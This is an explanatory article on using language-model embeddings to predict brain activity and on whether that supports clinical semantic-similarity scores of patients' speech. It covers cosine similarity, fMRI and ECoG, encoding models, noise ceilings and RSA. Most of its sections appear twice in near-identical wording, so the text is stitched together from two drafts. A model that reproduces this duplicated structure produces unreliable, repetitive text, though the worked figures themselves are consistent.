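# Word and sentence embeddings as a proxy for semantic processing: what brain-prediction studies of language models show

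## How embeddings are made, compared with each other and compared with the brain

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a language model uses to represent a word or a sentence. A model trained on enough text gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways, so the closeness of two vectors is a rough measure of how related the words are. Neuroscientists use embeddings to predict the brain activity of people who are reading or listening. Some clinical researchers use them to score how patients talk, and they justify this partly by the neuroscientists' success in predicting brain activity.

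When a clinician uses a program to score a patient's description of a picture for semantic similarity, the program assigns a vector to every word in the transcript, measures how close each vector is to the next, and averages the results. *Three dimensions of speech coherence in people with early psychosis*, for instance, did this with a Turkish version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It is harder to tell whether the average also measures something about the patient, such as how that person's mind stores meanings or moves from one to the next. A clinician also can't assume that a low score is the abnormal one. In *Systematic evaluation of semantic similarity across language models for schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, Nikzad, Cong and colleagues (2026) found mostly higher similarity in patients than in healthy volunteers, after earlier studies had disagreed.

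### Static, contextual and sentence embeddings

Embeddings rest on an idea from linguistics, the distributional hypothesis, which holds that the contexts in which people use a word reveal its meaning.

A static embedding gives each word one fixed vector. Word2vec, the best-known method, starts with a random vector for each word in a vocabulary and trains on a very large body of text. At each position, a small network predicts the neighbouring words from the current word's vector, or the current word from its neighbours' vectors, and the vectors are adjusted slightly to reduce the error. "Nurse" and "doctor" both occur near "hospital" and "patient", so training moves their vectors closer together. GloVe learns similar vectors from a table of how often words occur together across the whole text. Both methods produce a lookup table, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about a river as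 in one about a mortgage.

Contextual embeddings deal with that problem. A transformer, the type of network behind BERT, GPT-2 and current chatbots, also begins with one vector per token (a word or piece of a word). It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a weighted mixing step called attention adds information from other words in the text to each word's vector, so "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about fishing than in one about loans. BERT uses the words on both sides, while GPT-2 uses only the words that came before. Each layer produces its own version of the embeddings. GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, has 48 layers with 1,600 numbers per token in each, so researchers who report a result for "GPT-2 embeddings" have also chosen a layer. The choice matters because, according to Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, a review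 of the field, lower layers typically emphasise individual words and syntax while deeper layers tend to capture broader meaning.

A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole sentence. The simplest way to make one is to average the word vectors. With static embeddings, this discards word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. The other way is to train a model on tasks that require comparing or classifying sentences and take the vector it produces. Zhang and colleagues warn that such models often pick up on superficial statistical patterns in the training task, so even a purpose-built sentence embedding may not represent what the sentence means.

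### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is the cosine of the angle between them. To get it, multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here are three made-up vectors. Real ones have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

- doctor = (2, 1, 2)
- nurse = (1, 2, 2)
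- gravel = (2, −2, −1)

For "doctor" and "nurse", the products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each vector has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so the cosine is 8/(3 × 3), or 0.89. For "doctor" and "gravel", the products are 4, −2 and −2, which add up to zero, so the cosine is 0. "Nurse" and "gravel" have a cosine of −4/9, or −0.44. Cosines range from −1 to 1 and depend only on the vectors' directions, so doubling every number in a vector doesn't change its cosines.

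A patient who said only "doctor, nurse, gravel" would score the mean of 0.89 and −0.44, which is 0.22. The order "nurse, doctor, gravel" would score 0.44. Apart from the patient's words and their order, everything in the calculation comes from the embedding model. The cosines themselves may also be unreliable. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed mathematically that for some simple models they can be arbitrary.

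### What a brain recording contains

Most of the brain studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI. Active neurons use oxygen, the body sends more oxygen-rich blood than they need, and the surplus changes the local magnetic signal. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes, or voxels, two or three millimetres across, and measures them all every second or two. This gives decent spatial resolution across the whole brain, but poor temporal resolution. The blood response peaks about six seconds after the stimulus, as *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)* (2019) notes. A storyteller says something like eighteen words in that time, so each scan mixes the responses to many words.

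Electrocorticography (ECoG) is fast enough to separate the brain's responses to individual words. Surgeons place electrodes on the surface of the brain, usually to find the source of a patient's epilepsy, and the electrodes record while the patient listens to speech. *The “Podcast” ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension* describes a typical collection: nine participants, 1,330 electrodes and a 30-minute story of more than 5,000 words. Researchers usually analyse high-gamma activity, fluctuations of roughly 70 to 200 cycles per second in the recording, which *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* uses for the same nine people. Coverage is uneven because surgeons place the electrodes where they need them. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, an analysis of nine patients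 who heard the same podcast, 46 electrodes lay in the inferior frontal gyrus, a region important for language, but only six in the temporal pole. The most precisely timed evidence about healthy language processing also comes from neurosurgical patients, usually with epilepsy.

Many studies report their results for the language network. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, describe it as a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, on the left side in most people. These areas respond to spoken, written and signed language, and are active during both speaking and understanding. Damage to them in adulthood causes aphasia, the loss of language abilities. Their position differs from person to person, so averaging many brains blurs them with neighbouring areas that have other functions.

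To avoid that, researchers use a short task, called a localizer, to find the network separately in each participant. Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested one on 24 adults in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*. In some blocks, participants read twelve-word sentences, one word at a time, and in others, twelve pronounceable nonwords such as "tuping" and "wornetist". Within each of five broad regions, the tenth of voxels with the strongest preference for sentences over nonwords counts as that person's language network.

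Real sentences differ from nonword lists in having familiar words, grammar and meaning, and Fedorenko and colleagues report that the language network is sensitive to all of these, down to the structure of single words. Embeddings that predict the network well could be doing so through any of them. Forkel and Hagoort (2024) dispute this view of the network in *Redefining language networks*, arguing that language depends on interactions across widespread cortical and subcortical regions and the white matter that links them. Fedorenko and colleagues agree that language use draws on other systems, so the disagreement may partly be one of emphasis, but a prediction score for the core areas still leaves the rest out.

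### An encoding model, step by step

An encoding model is a regression that predicts recorded brain responses from features of the language a person reads or hears. Encoding models are the standard tool. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025, and 22 of them used one.

*A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models* (LeBel, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) describes fMRI recordings of eight people who each listened to 27 stories, about six hours in total, from *The Moth*, a podcast of autobiographical stories. The researchers transcribed the stories and marked when each word was spoken. Participants heard one of the stories in each of five sessions, and the researchers kept that story for testing.

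Each word then needs a vector. The dataset comes with a static embedding of 985 numbers per word, so a three-word phrase becomes a table of three rows and 985 columns. To test a contextual embedding, a researcher feeds the transcript to a transformer and records the activations of one layer at each word. The rest of the analysis is the same for both kinds of embedding.

A two-second scan covers about six words, so the word vectors have to be combined into one row per scan. LeBel and colleagues use a filter that blends the vectors of the words around each scan time. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) sums the vectors of all the words within each 1.5-second scan. There is now one row per scan, but the blood response to the words in a row comes later. The usual remedy is to enter the features several times at different delays. *The Voxelwise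 Encoding Model framework*, a tutorial by Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), gives an example with a scan every two seconds, in which the model predicts the response at 30 seconds from the features at 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 seconds. Each feature gets its own weight at each delay, so the model can fit both slow and quick voxels. With ECoG, researchers can skip these steps and use the signal in short windows around each word.

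Delays multiply the number of weights. With 985 features and five delays, every voxel has 4,925 of them, and LeBel and colleagues' training stories supply fewer than 10,000 scans to fit them on. One layer of GPT2-XL would bring 8,000. An ordinary regression with that much freedom would fit the noise in the recording along with the signal. Ridge regression restrains it by charging for large weights. *Syntactic Structure Processing in the Brain while Listening* (2023) gives the usual form, which is to find the weights W that minimise

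‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Y is the table of recorded responses and X is the table of delayed features. Both have a row for each scan, and Y has a column for each voxel. The first term is the squared error of the prediction, and the second, the penalty, is the sum of the squared weights. λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)* chose λ separately for each voxel by testing values on parts of the training data.

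To test the fit, the researcher multiplies the features of the held-out story by W to predict each voxel's time course, then correlates the prediction with the recording. This correlation, usually averaged over voxels, is the embedding's neural predictivity, which some papers call a brain score. A shuffled split, which holds out scattered samples, can inflate the score because their near-identical neighbours stay in the training data. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* instead used contiguous stretches of the story as test data.

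A significant score on new data supports the fairly modest conclusion that "some information represented in the features is also encoded in the brain", as Dupré la Tour and colleagues put it. We can't tell from the score alone which information that is.

### The noise ceiling

Nobody gets a correlation of 1, because the recording contains noise that no model of the stimulus could predict. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score possible given that noise. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the formula for the simplest situation, in which one person hears the same thing n times and the researcher averages the recordings:

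ceiling = √( S / (S + N/n) )

S is the variance of the part of the response that the stimulus drives, and N is the variance of the noise in a single recording. Suppose N is three times S. The ceiling is then √(1/4) = 0.5 with one recording and √(1/1.6) = 0.79 with five, as for the test story above. An embedding whose predictions correlate at 0.6 with the noise-free response would score 0.30 on the single recording and about 0.47 on the average of five. Dividing each score by its ceiling gives 0.6 both times, which is why papers report "percent of explainable" scores and not raw ones.

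Researchers cannot observe the noise-free response, so they estimate the ceiling from repetitions. Because stories are long, many experiments play each one to a person only once and treat different people as the repetitions. Maier and colleagues show that, because people's brains differ, the common estimators then tend to put the ceiling too low, which makes the corrected score too high. The 43-model comparison of 2021 introduced one of these estimators, which predicts one person's recording from other people's and extrapolates to an infinite number of people. The extrapolation assumes that prediction accuracy levels off quickly as people are added, which may explain why papers so often report models that score above the estimated ceiling.

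In such cases, Maier and colleagues advise reporting an interval from the raw score to the corrected score. An embedding with a raw score of 0.3 and an estimated ceiling of 0.5 would then have a wide interval, from 0.3 to 0.6. They checked their algebra on recordings of people looking at pictures and watching a television episode, and did not examine language experiments. But the algebra doesn't depend on the stimulus, and differences between people are if anything larger in language areas than in early sensory ones. When a study's main result is close to 100 percent of the ceiling, it is therefore worth checking how the researchers estimated the ceiling.

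### Comparing similarities instead of predicting responses

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether items that are alike in the model are also alike in the brain, without fitting a regression.

Suppose a model produces embeddings for three sentences: (A) "The surgeon closed the wound", (B) "The doctor stitched the cut" and (C) "The train left at noon". The cosines between the embeddings are 0.9 for A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 0.3 for B and C. A participant reads the same sentences in the scanner, and the researcher correlates the patterns of activity that they evoke across the voxels of some region. If these correlations are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, they are smaller than the cosines but put the pairs in the same order, so the rank correlation between the two sets is 1. If the brain correlations were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 instead, the rank correlation would be −0.5. Most researchers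 use dissimilarities (one minus the similarity), which give the same rank correlation. Three pairs are far too few to conclude anything from, but 200 sentences would give 19,900 pairs.

Studies that use RSA also adjust their raw scores. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) computed a score for each participant, divided it by that participant's noise ceiling, took the median across participants, and used the best-scoring layer as the model's result. Picking the best of dozens of layers raises the score slightly by chance, unless the layer is chosen using separate data.

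An encoding model's regression can reweight every dimension of the embedding, while standard RSA and cosine similarity use the embedding's geometry as it stands. Suppose a voxel responds to words exactly in proportion to the first number in the made-up vectors above. The regression can predict this voxel perfectly by giving that number a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of 0. "Doctor" and "gravel" both have a 2 there, so the voxel responds to them identically, even though the cosine between them is 0. It responds differently to "nurse", the supposed near-synonym of "doctor". Standard RSA can't discard the two numbers that are irrelevant to this voxel.

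Some studies use ECoG to claim that brain and model embeddings share a geometry. *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language* treats the readings from 81 electrodes in the inferior frontal gyrus of three patients as a "brain embedding" of each word, and tests whether a mapping between brain embeddings and model embeddings carries over to words outside the training data. This is a demanding test, and its result is more interesting than a plain correlation. But the mapping is fitted, so the match is in the geometry after reweighting, whereas a clinical score uses the geometry before reweighting.

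### The four claims behind a clinical score

The step from the brain studies to clinical use can be called the proxy inference. The reasoning is that because embeddings predict brain responses, distances between embeddings measure a person's semantic processing. This combines four claims that need separate evidence.

1. Embeddings predict brain responses to language.
2. They do so because they carry meaning.
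3. The cosine between two embeddings tracks how close two words or sentences are in meaning.
4. The cosine scores of a patient's speech track that patient's semantic processing.

Encoding models directly test whether embeddings predict brain responses. The open questions are mostly about how much of the explainable response embeddings predict, and how that amount depends on the test split and noise ceiling.

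It is harder to show that the predictions depend on meaning, because a vector for a word in a story also carries information about how common the word is, where it stands in the sentence and what kind of word it is, and the brain responds to all of these. Dupré la Tour and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from vision. Labels for the objects and actions in film clips predicted activity in early visual areas, which respond to simple properties such as motion, but only because certain kinds of object tend to go with certain kinds of motion. When the researchers added motion features to the model, the labels predicted only the areas that respond to categories of things.

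*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) proposes a similar set of controls for language, including random features with the same number of dimensions and real features misaligned in time with the recording. In Jia's reanalysis of three datasets, none of the language-model features beat both the baseline and the best control. I think the list of controls is more useful than this result, because only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive raw correlation. Testing features in a pipeline where they predict almost nothing can't show much about why they predict well in others.

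## How embeddings are made, compared with each other and compared with the brain

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a language model uses to represent a word or sentence. A model trained on enough text gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways, so the closeness of two vectors roughly measures how related the words are. Neuroscientists use embeddings to predict the brain activity of people reading or listening. Some clinical researchers use embeddings to score how patients talk, and they justify this partly by the neuroscientists' success in predicting brain activity.

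To measure semantic similarity in a patient's speech, a clinician can ask the patient to describe a picture and run the transcript through a scoring program. The program assigns a vector to every word, calculates how close each vector is to the next, and averages the results. *Three dimensions of speech coherence in people with early psychosis*, for instance, used a Turkish version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It is harder to tell whether the average also measures something about the patient, such as how that person's mind stores meanings or gets from one to the next. A low score isn't necessarily the abnormal one, either. Earlier studies disagreed about the direction, and Nikzad, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of semantic similarity across language models for schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, found mostly higher similarity in patients than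 in healthy volunteers.

### Static, contextual and sentence embeddings

Embeddings rest on an idea from linguistics, the distributional hypothesis, which holds that the contexts in which people use a word reveal its meaning.

A static embedding gives each word one fixed vector. Word2vec, the best-known method, starts with a random vector for each word in a vocabulary and processes a very large body of text. At each position, a small network predicts the neighbouring words from the current word's vector (or the current word from its neighbours' vectors), and each error shifts the numbers in the vectors slightly. "Nurse" and "doctor" both occur near "hospital" and "patient", so training moves their vectors closer together. GloVe gets a similar result from a table of how often words occur together across the whole text. Both methods produce a lookup table with one row per word, so "bank" has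 the same vector whether it refers to a river bank or a mortgage lender.

Contextual embeddings deal with that problem. A transformer, the type of network behind BERT, GPT-2 and current chatbots, starts with one vector per token (a word or piece of a word) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a weighted mixing step called attention adds information from other words in the text to each word's vector, so "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about fishing than in one about loans. BERT uses the words on both sides, while GPT-2 uses only the words that came before. Each layer produces its own embeddings. GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, has 48 layers with 1,600 numbers per token in each, so anyone reporting a result for "GPT-2 embeddings" has also chosen a layer. The choice matters because lower layers typically emphasise individual words and syntax, while deeper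 layers tend to capture broader meaning, according to a review by Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) in *Linguistics and Human Brain*.

A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole sentence. The simplest way to make one is to average the word vectors. With static embeddings, this loses word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. Another way is to train a model on tasks that require comparing or classifying sentences and take the vector it produces. Zhang and colleagues warn that such models often pick up on superficial statistical patterns, so their embeddings may not represent what the sentences mean.

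### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is the cosine of the angle between them. To get it, multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here are three made-up vectors. Real ones have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

- doctor = (2, 1, 2)
- nurse = (1, 2, 2)
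- gravel = (2, −2, −1)

For "doctor" and "nurse", the products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each vector has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so the cosine is 8/(3 × 3), or 0.89. For "doctor" and "gravel", the products 4, −2 and −2 add up to 0, so the cosine is 0. The cosine for "nurse" and "gravel" is −4/9, or −0.44. Cosines range from −1 to 1 and depend only on the vectors' directions, so doubling every number in a vector changes none of its cosines.

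A patient who said "doctor, nurse, gravel" would score the mean of 0.89 and −0.44, which is 0.22. The order "nurse, doctor, gravel" would score 0.44. Everything in the calculation except the words and their order comes from the embedding model. The cosines themselves may not be trustworthy, since *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed mathematically that they can be arbitrary for some simple models.

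### What a brain recording contains

Most of the brain studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Active neurons use oxygen, the body sends more oxygen-rich blood than they need, and the surplus changes the local magnetic signal. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, typically two or three millimetres across, and measures all of them every second or two. This covers the whole brain at a decent spatial resolution, but the timing is poor. The blood response peaks about six seconds after the stimulus, as *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)* (2019) notes, and a storyteller says roughly eighteen words in that time, so each scan mixes the responses to many words.

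Electrocorticography, or ECoG, is fast enough to separate the brain's responses to successive words. Surgeons place electrodes on the surface of the brain, usually to find the source of a patient's epilepsy, and the electrodes record while the patient listens to speech. *The “Podcast” ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension* describes a typical dataset: nine participants, 1,330 electrodes and a 30-minute story of more than 5,000 words. Researchers usually analyse high-gamma activity, fast fluctuations of roughly 70 to 200 cycles per second, as in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*. Coverage of the brain is uneven because surgeons place the electrodes where they need them for treatment. The analysis in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* used 46 electrodes in the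 inferior frontal gyrus, a region important for language, but only six in the temporal pole. The most precisely timed evidence about ordinary language processing also comes from neurosurgical patients, usually people with epilepsy.

Many studies report their results for the language network. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, describe it as a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, on the left side in most people. These areas respond to spoken, written and signed language, and are active during speaking as well as understanding. Damage to them in adulthood causes aphasia, a loss of language abilities. Their position differs from person to person, so averaging across brains blurs them with neighbouring areas that have other functions.

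To avoid that, researchers find the network separately in each participant with a short task called a localizer. Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, tested one on 24 adults, who read twelve-word sentences one word at a time and, in other blocks, twelve pronounceable nonwords such as "tuping" and "wornetist". In each of five broad regions, the tenth of voxels with the strongest preference for sentences over nonwords counts as part of that person's language network.

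This contrast limits what a good prediction can show. Real sentences differ from nonword lists in having familiar words, grammar and meaning, and Fedorenko and colleagues report that the language network is sensitive to all of these, down to the structure of single words. Embeddings could therefore predict the network well by capturing any of them. Forkel and Hagoort (2024) disagree about the network itself, arguing in *Redefining language networks* that language depends on interactions across widespread cortical and subcortical regions and the white matter that links them. Fedorenko and colleagues agree that language use draws on other systems, so the disagreement may be partly one of emphasis, but a prediction score for the core areas leaves out those other regions and their connections.

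### An encoding model, step by step

An encoding model is a regression that predicts recorded brain responses from features of the language a person reads or hears. Encoding models are the standard tool, used in 22 of the 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025 reviewed in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025).

In *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*, LeBel, Wagner and colleagues (2023) scanned eight people while each listened to about six hours of *The Moth*, a podcast of autobiographical stories. The researchers transcribed the 27 stories and marked when each word was spoken. They played one story in each of five sessions and kept it for testing.

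Each word then needs a vector. The dataset includes a static embedding of 985 numbers per word, so a three-word phrase becomes a table of three rows and 985 columns. To test a contextual embedding instead, a researcher feeds the transcript to a transformer and records one layer's activations at each word. The remaining steps are the same for both kinds of embedding.

Each two-second scan covers about six words, so the word vectors have to be combined into one row per scan. LeBel and colleagues use a filter that blends the vectors of the words around each scan time. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), the researchers summed the vectors of all the words within each 1.5-second scan. Because the blood response lags behind the words, researchers usually also enter the features several times at different delays. In *The Voxelwise Encoding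 Model framework*, a tutorial, Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025) give the example of a scan every two seconds, where the model predicts the response at 30 seconds from the features at 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 seconds. Each feature gets its own weight at each delay, so the same model can fit voxels that respond slowly or quickly. With ECoG, researchers can skip these steps and take the signal in short windows around each word.

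Delays multiply the number of weights. With 985 features and five delays, every voxel has 4,925 of them, and LeBel and colleagues' training stories supply fewer than 10,000 scans to fit them on. One layer of GPT2-XL would bring 8,000. An ordinary regression with that much freedom would fit the noise in the recording along with the signal. Ridge regression adds a charge for large weights. *Syntactic Structure Processing in the Brain while Listening* (2023) gives the usual form, which is to find the weights W that minimise

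‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Y is the table of recorded responses, with a row for each scan and a column for each voxel. X holds the delayed features, also with a row for each scan. The first term is the squared error of the prediction, and the second, the penalty, is the sum of the squared weights. λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)* chose λ separately for each voxel by trying values on parts of the training data.

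To test the embedding, the researcher multiplies the features of the held-out story by W, which gives a predicted time course for every voxel, and correlates it with the recorded one. This correlation, usually averaged over voxels, is the embedding's neural predictivity, which some papers call a brain score. The choice of test data matters a good deal because a shuffled split, which holds out scattered samples, leaves their near-identical neighbours in the training data and can inflate the score. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* held out contiguous stretches of the story instead.

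Dupré la Tour and colleagues draw the fairly modest conclusion that a brain area with a significant score on new data represents some of the information in the features. The score alone doesn't show which information.

### The noise ceiling

Nobody gets a correlation of 1, because the recording contains noise that no model of the stimulus could predict. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score possible given that noise. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the formula for the simplest situation, in which one person hears the same thing n times and the researcher averages the recordings:

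ceiling = √( S / (S + N/n) )

S is the variance of the stimulus-driven part of the response, and N is the variance of the noise in a single recording. Suppose the noise variance is three times the signal variance. With one recording the ceiling is √(1/4) = 0.5. With five recordings, as for the test story above, it is √(1/1.6) = 0.79. An embedding whose predictions correlate at 0.6 with the noise-free response would score 0.30 on the single recording and about 0.47 on the average of five. Dividing each score by its ceiling gives 0.6 both times, which is why many papers report scores as a fraction of the ceiling.

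Nobody can observe the noise-free response, so researchers estimate the ceiling from repetitions. Because stories are long, many experiments play each one to a person only once and treat different people as the repetitions. But people's brains differ, and Maier and colleagues show that the common estimators then tend to underestimate the ceiling, which makes the corrected score too high. One of these methods, from a 2021 comparison of 43 language models, predicts one person's recording from other people's and extrapolates to an infinite number of people. The extrapolation assumes that prediction accuracy levels off quickly as people are added, which may explain why papers so often report models that score above the supposed maximum.

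For such cases, Maier and colleagues advise reporting an interval from the raw score to the corrected one. An embedding with a raw score of 0.3 and an estimated ceiling of 0.5 would have an interval of 0.3 to 0.6. They checked their algebra on recordings of people looking at pictures and watching a television episode, and did not examine language experiments. But the algebra doesn't depend on the stimulus, and people's responses vary more in language areas than in early sensory ones. It is therefore worth checking how researchers estimated the ceiling when they report a score close to 100 percent of it.

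### Comparing similarities instead of predicting responses

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether items that are similar in the model are also similar in the brain, without fitting a regression.

Three sentences can illustrate the comparison: (A) "The surgeon closed the wound", (B) "The doctor stitched the cut" and (C) "The train left at noon". The cosines between their embeddings might be 0.9 for A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 0.3 for B and C. A participant reads the same sentences in the scanner, and the researcher correlates, pair by pair, the patterns of activity they evoke across the voxels of some brain region. These correlations might be 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. They are smaller than the cosines but put the pairs in the same order, so the rank correlation between the two sets is 1. If the brain correlations were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 instead, the rank correlation would be −0.5.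 Most researchers use dissimilarities (one minus the similarity), which give the same rank correlation. Three sentences give only three pairs, far too few to conclude anything from, whereas 200 sentences give 19,900.

*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) computed an RSA score for each participant, divided it by that participant's noise ceiling, and reported the median across participants. It used the best-scoring layer as the model's result. Picking the best of dozens of layers raises the score slightly by chance, unless the layer is chosen using separate data.

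An encoding model differs from RSA in that its regression can reweight every dimension of the embedding. Suppose a voxel responds to words exactly in proportion to the first number in the made-up vectors above. The regression can put all its weight on that number, ignore the other two, and predict the voxel's responses almost perfectly. "Doctor" and "gravel" both have 2 as their first number, so the voxel responds to them identically, although the cosine between them is 0. It responds differently to "nurse", whose cosine with "doctor" is 0.89. Standard RSA can't discard the two irrelevant numbers because, like a cosine, it uses the geometry of the embedding as it stands.

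Some researchers claim a shared geometry. In *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language*, they recorded from 81 electrodes in the inferior frontal gyrus of three patients and treated the 81 readings for each word as its "brain embedding". They then tested whether a mapping between brain embeddings and model embeddings carried over to words outside the training data. This test is demanding, but the mapping is still fitted, so the match is in the geometry after reweighting. A clinical score uses the geometry without that reweighting.

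### The four claims behind a clinical score

The step from the brain studies to the clinic is the proxy inference that, because embeddings predict brain responses, distances between embeddings measure a person's semantic processing. This inference combines four claims that need separate evidence.

1. Embeddings predict brain responses to language.
2. They do so because they carry meaning.
3. The cosine between two embeddings tracks how close two words or sentences are in meaning.
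4. The cosine scores of a patient's speech track that patient's semantic processing.

Researchers use encoding models to test directly whether embeddings predict brain responses. The open questions are mostly about how much of the explainable response the embeddings predict, and how that amount depends on the test split and noise ceiling.

It is harder to establish that embeddings predict brain activity because they capture meaning. The vector for a word in a story also carries information about the word's frequency, position in the sentence and part of speech, and the brain may respond to any of these. Dupré la Tour and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from vision. Labels for the objects and actions in film clips predicted activity in early visual areas, which respond to simple properties such as motion. This happened only because what is on the screen is correlated with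 how it moves. Once the researchers added motion features to the same model, the labels predicted only the areas that respond to categories of things.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) proposes similar controls for language, including random features with the same number of dimensions and real features misaligned in time with the recording. In Jia's reanalysis of three datasets, no language-model result beat both the baseline and the best control. The proposed controls are probably more useful than this finding, because only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive raw correlation. An analysis in which features predict almost nothing is poor evidence about why they predict well in other analyses.

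Psychologists can test the claim about cosines without brain data by asking people how similar two words are and comparing the answers with the cosines. The encoding results don't support the claim much, because a regression can reweight an embedding's dimensions, while a cosine uses them as they are.

The clinician cares about the claim as it applies to individual patients, but the vector for "gravel" comes from text that other people wrote. A patient who met a kind nurse after falling on a gravel path has a good reason to connect the two words, and the program will still give the pair −0.44. *Trajectories through semantic spaces in schizophrenia and the relationship to ripple bursts* lists as a limitation its assumption that one fixed embedding model approximates the inner meanings of patients and healthy people to a similar degree. The study's similarity measure did predict the time people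 took to get from one word to the next equally well in both groups. That is useful support for the assumption, though it comes from a fairly small sample and concerns groups rather than individuals.

The tasks also differ, since people in the encoding studies mostly listen or read, while a clinical score comes from speech that the patient produces. This difference may matter less than it seems, because the language network handles both comprehension and production, according to Fedorenko and colleagues. But they also place knowledge and reasoning largely in other networks. A problem in those networks, or a lapse of working memory, could cause rambling speech, which would lower the cosine similarities even if the patient's grasp of word meanings were intact.

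## Predicting responses to nouns and stories from word vectors, 2008 to 2019

The claim that embeddings predict brain responses is a decade older than BERT and GPT-2. In 2008 a team based mostly at Carnegie Mellon University tested it with vectors of only 25 numbers per word. Later researchers used far longer vectors and then added context, but it's still unclear how much the context improved the predictions.

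### Sixty nouns and 25 verbs

Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*, scanned nine college-age volunteers while they looked at 60 concrete nouns, each paired with a picture of the object. There were five nouns from each of twelve categories, such as animals, tools, vegetables and vehicles. Each volunteer saw every item six times. The researchers averaged each volunteer's six responses to a noun into one brain image, then subtracted the mean of all 60 images so that only the differences between nouns remained.

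To make the vectors, they picked 25 verbs, mostly to do with sensing, moving and handling things: "eat", "taste", "push", "ride" and so on. A noun's vector records how often the noun occurs near each verb in a trillion-word collection of text, rescaled so that every vector has length 1. "Celery" gets 0.84 for "eat". (They had to leave out the past tense of "see", because a saw was one of the 60 objects.) The model predicts the activation of voxel v for a word w as a weighted sum:

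y_v = c_v1 f_1(w) + c_v2 f_2(w) + … + c_v25 f_25(w)

Here f_i(w) is the word's value for verb i, and c_vi is a weight that regression estimates from the scans. If a voxel has a large weight for "eat", the model predicts a strong response to celery and to any other noun that often appears with "eat" in text, including nouns the volunteer never saw in the scanner.

To test the model, the researchers fitted it to 58 of the 60 nouns and predicted a brain image for each of the two left out. They then matched the two predicted images to the two real ones, choosing the pairing whose images had the higher cosine similarity across the 500 voxels with the most stable responses. Guessing would be right half the time. They repeated the test for all 1,770 possible pairs of nouns in each volunteer, then ran some harder versions.

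| Test | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Any two held-out nouns | 0.77 |
| The same, with both nouns' categories removed from the training data | 0.70 |
| Two held-out nouns from the same category | 0.62 |
| Any two held-out nouns, with 25 random words in place of the verbs (average of 115 sets) | 0.60 |
| Guessing | 0.50 |

In the main test, the nine volunteers' scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.85, all above 0.62, the threshold for significance in a single volunteer. Volunteers who moved their heads more scored lower, so noise probably reduced some of the scores.

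The 0.77 accuracy is a bit less impressive than it looks, because 1,650 of the 1,770 pairs combine nouns from different categories. Telling celery from an airplane is much easier than telling celery from corn, and one volunteer's accuracy was only 0.52 for pairs within the same category. But the 0.70 is hard to dismiss, because the model usually matched celery and airplane to the right images without having trained on any vegetables or vehicles.

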